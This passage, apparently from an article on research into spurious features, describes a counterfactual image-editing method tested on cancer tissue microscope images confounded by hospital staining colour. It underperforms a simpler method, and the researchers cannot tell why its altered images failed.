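The ninth dataset contained microscope images of tissue with and without cancer, and the misleading feature was the hospital's characteristic colouring. The counterfactual method left average accuracy at 75.4%, while a much simpler method reached 81.8%. Delzer and Bender looked for the reason in the altered pictures. The cells had changed in some and mainly the colour in others, and a few changes were almost invisible, but the pictures looked plausible and the changes didn't resemble random noise. Without a pathologist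 or correct versions of the pictures for comparison, they couldn't tell what had gone wrong.
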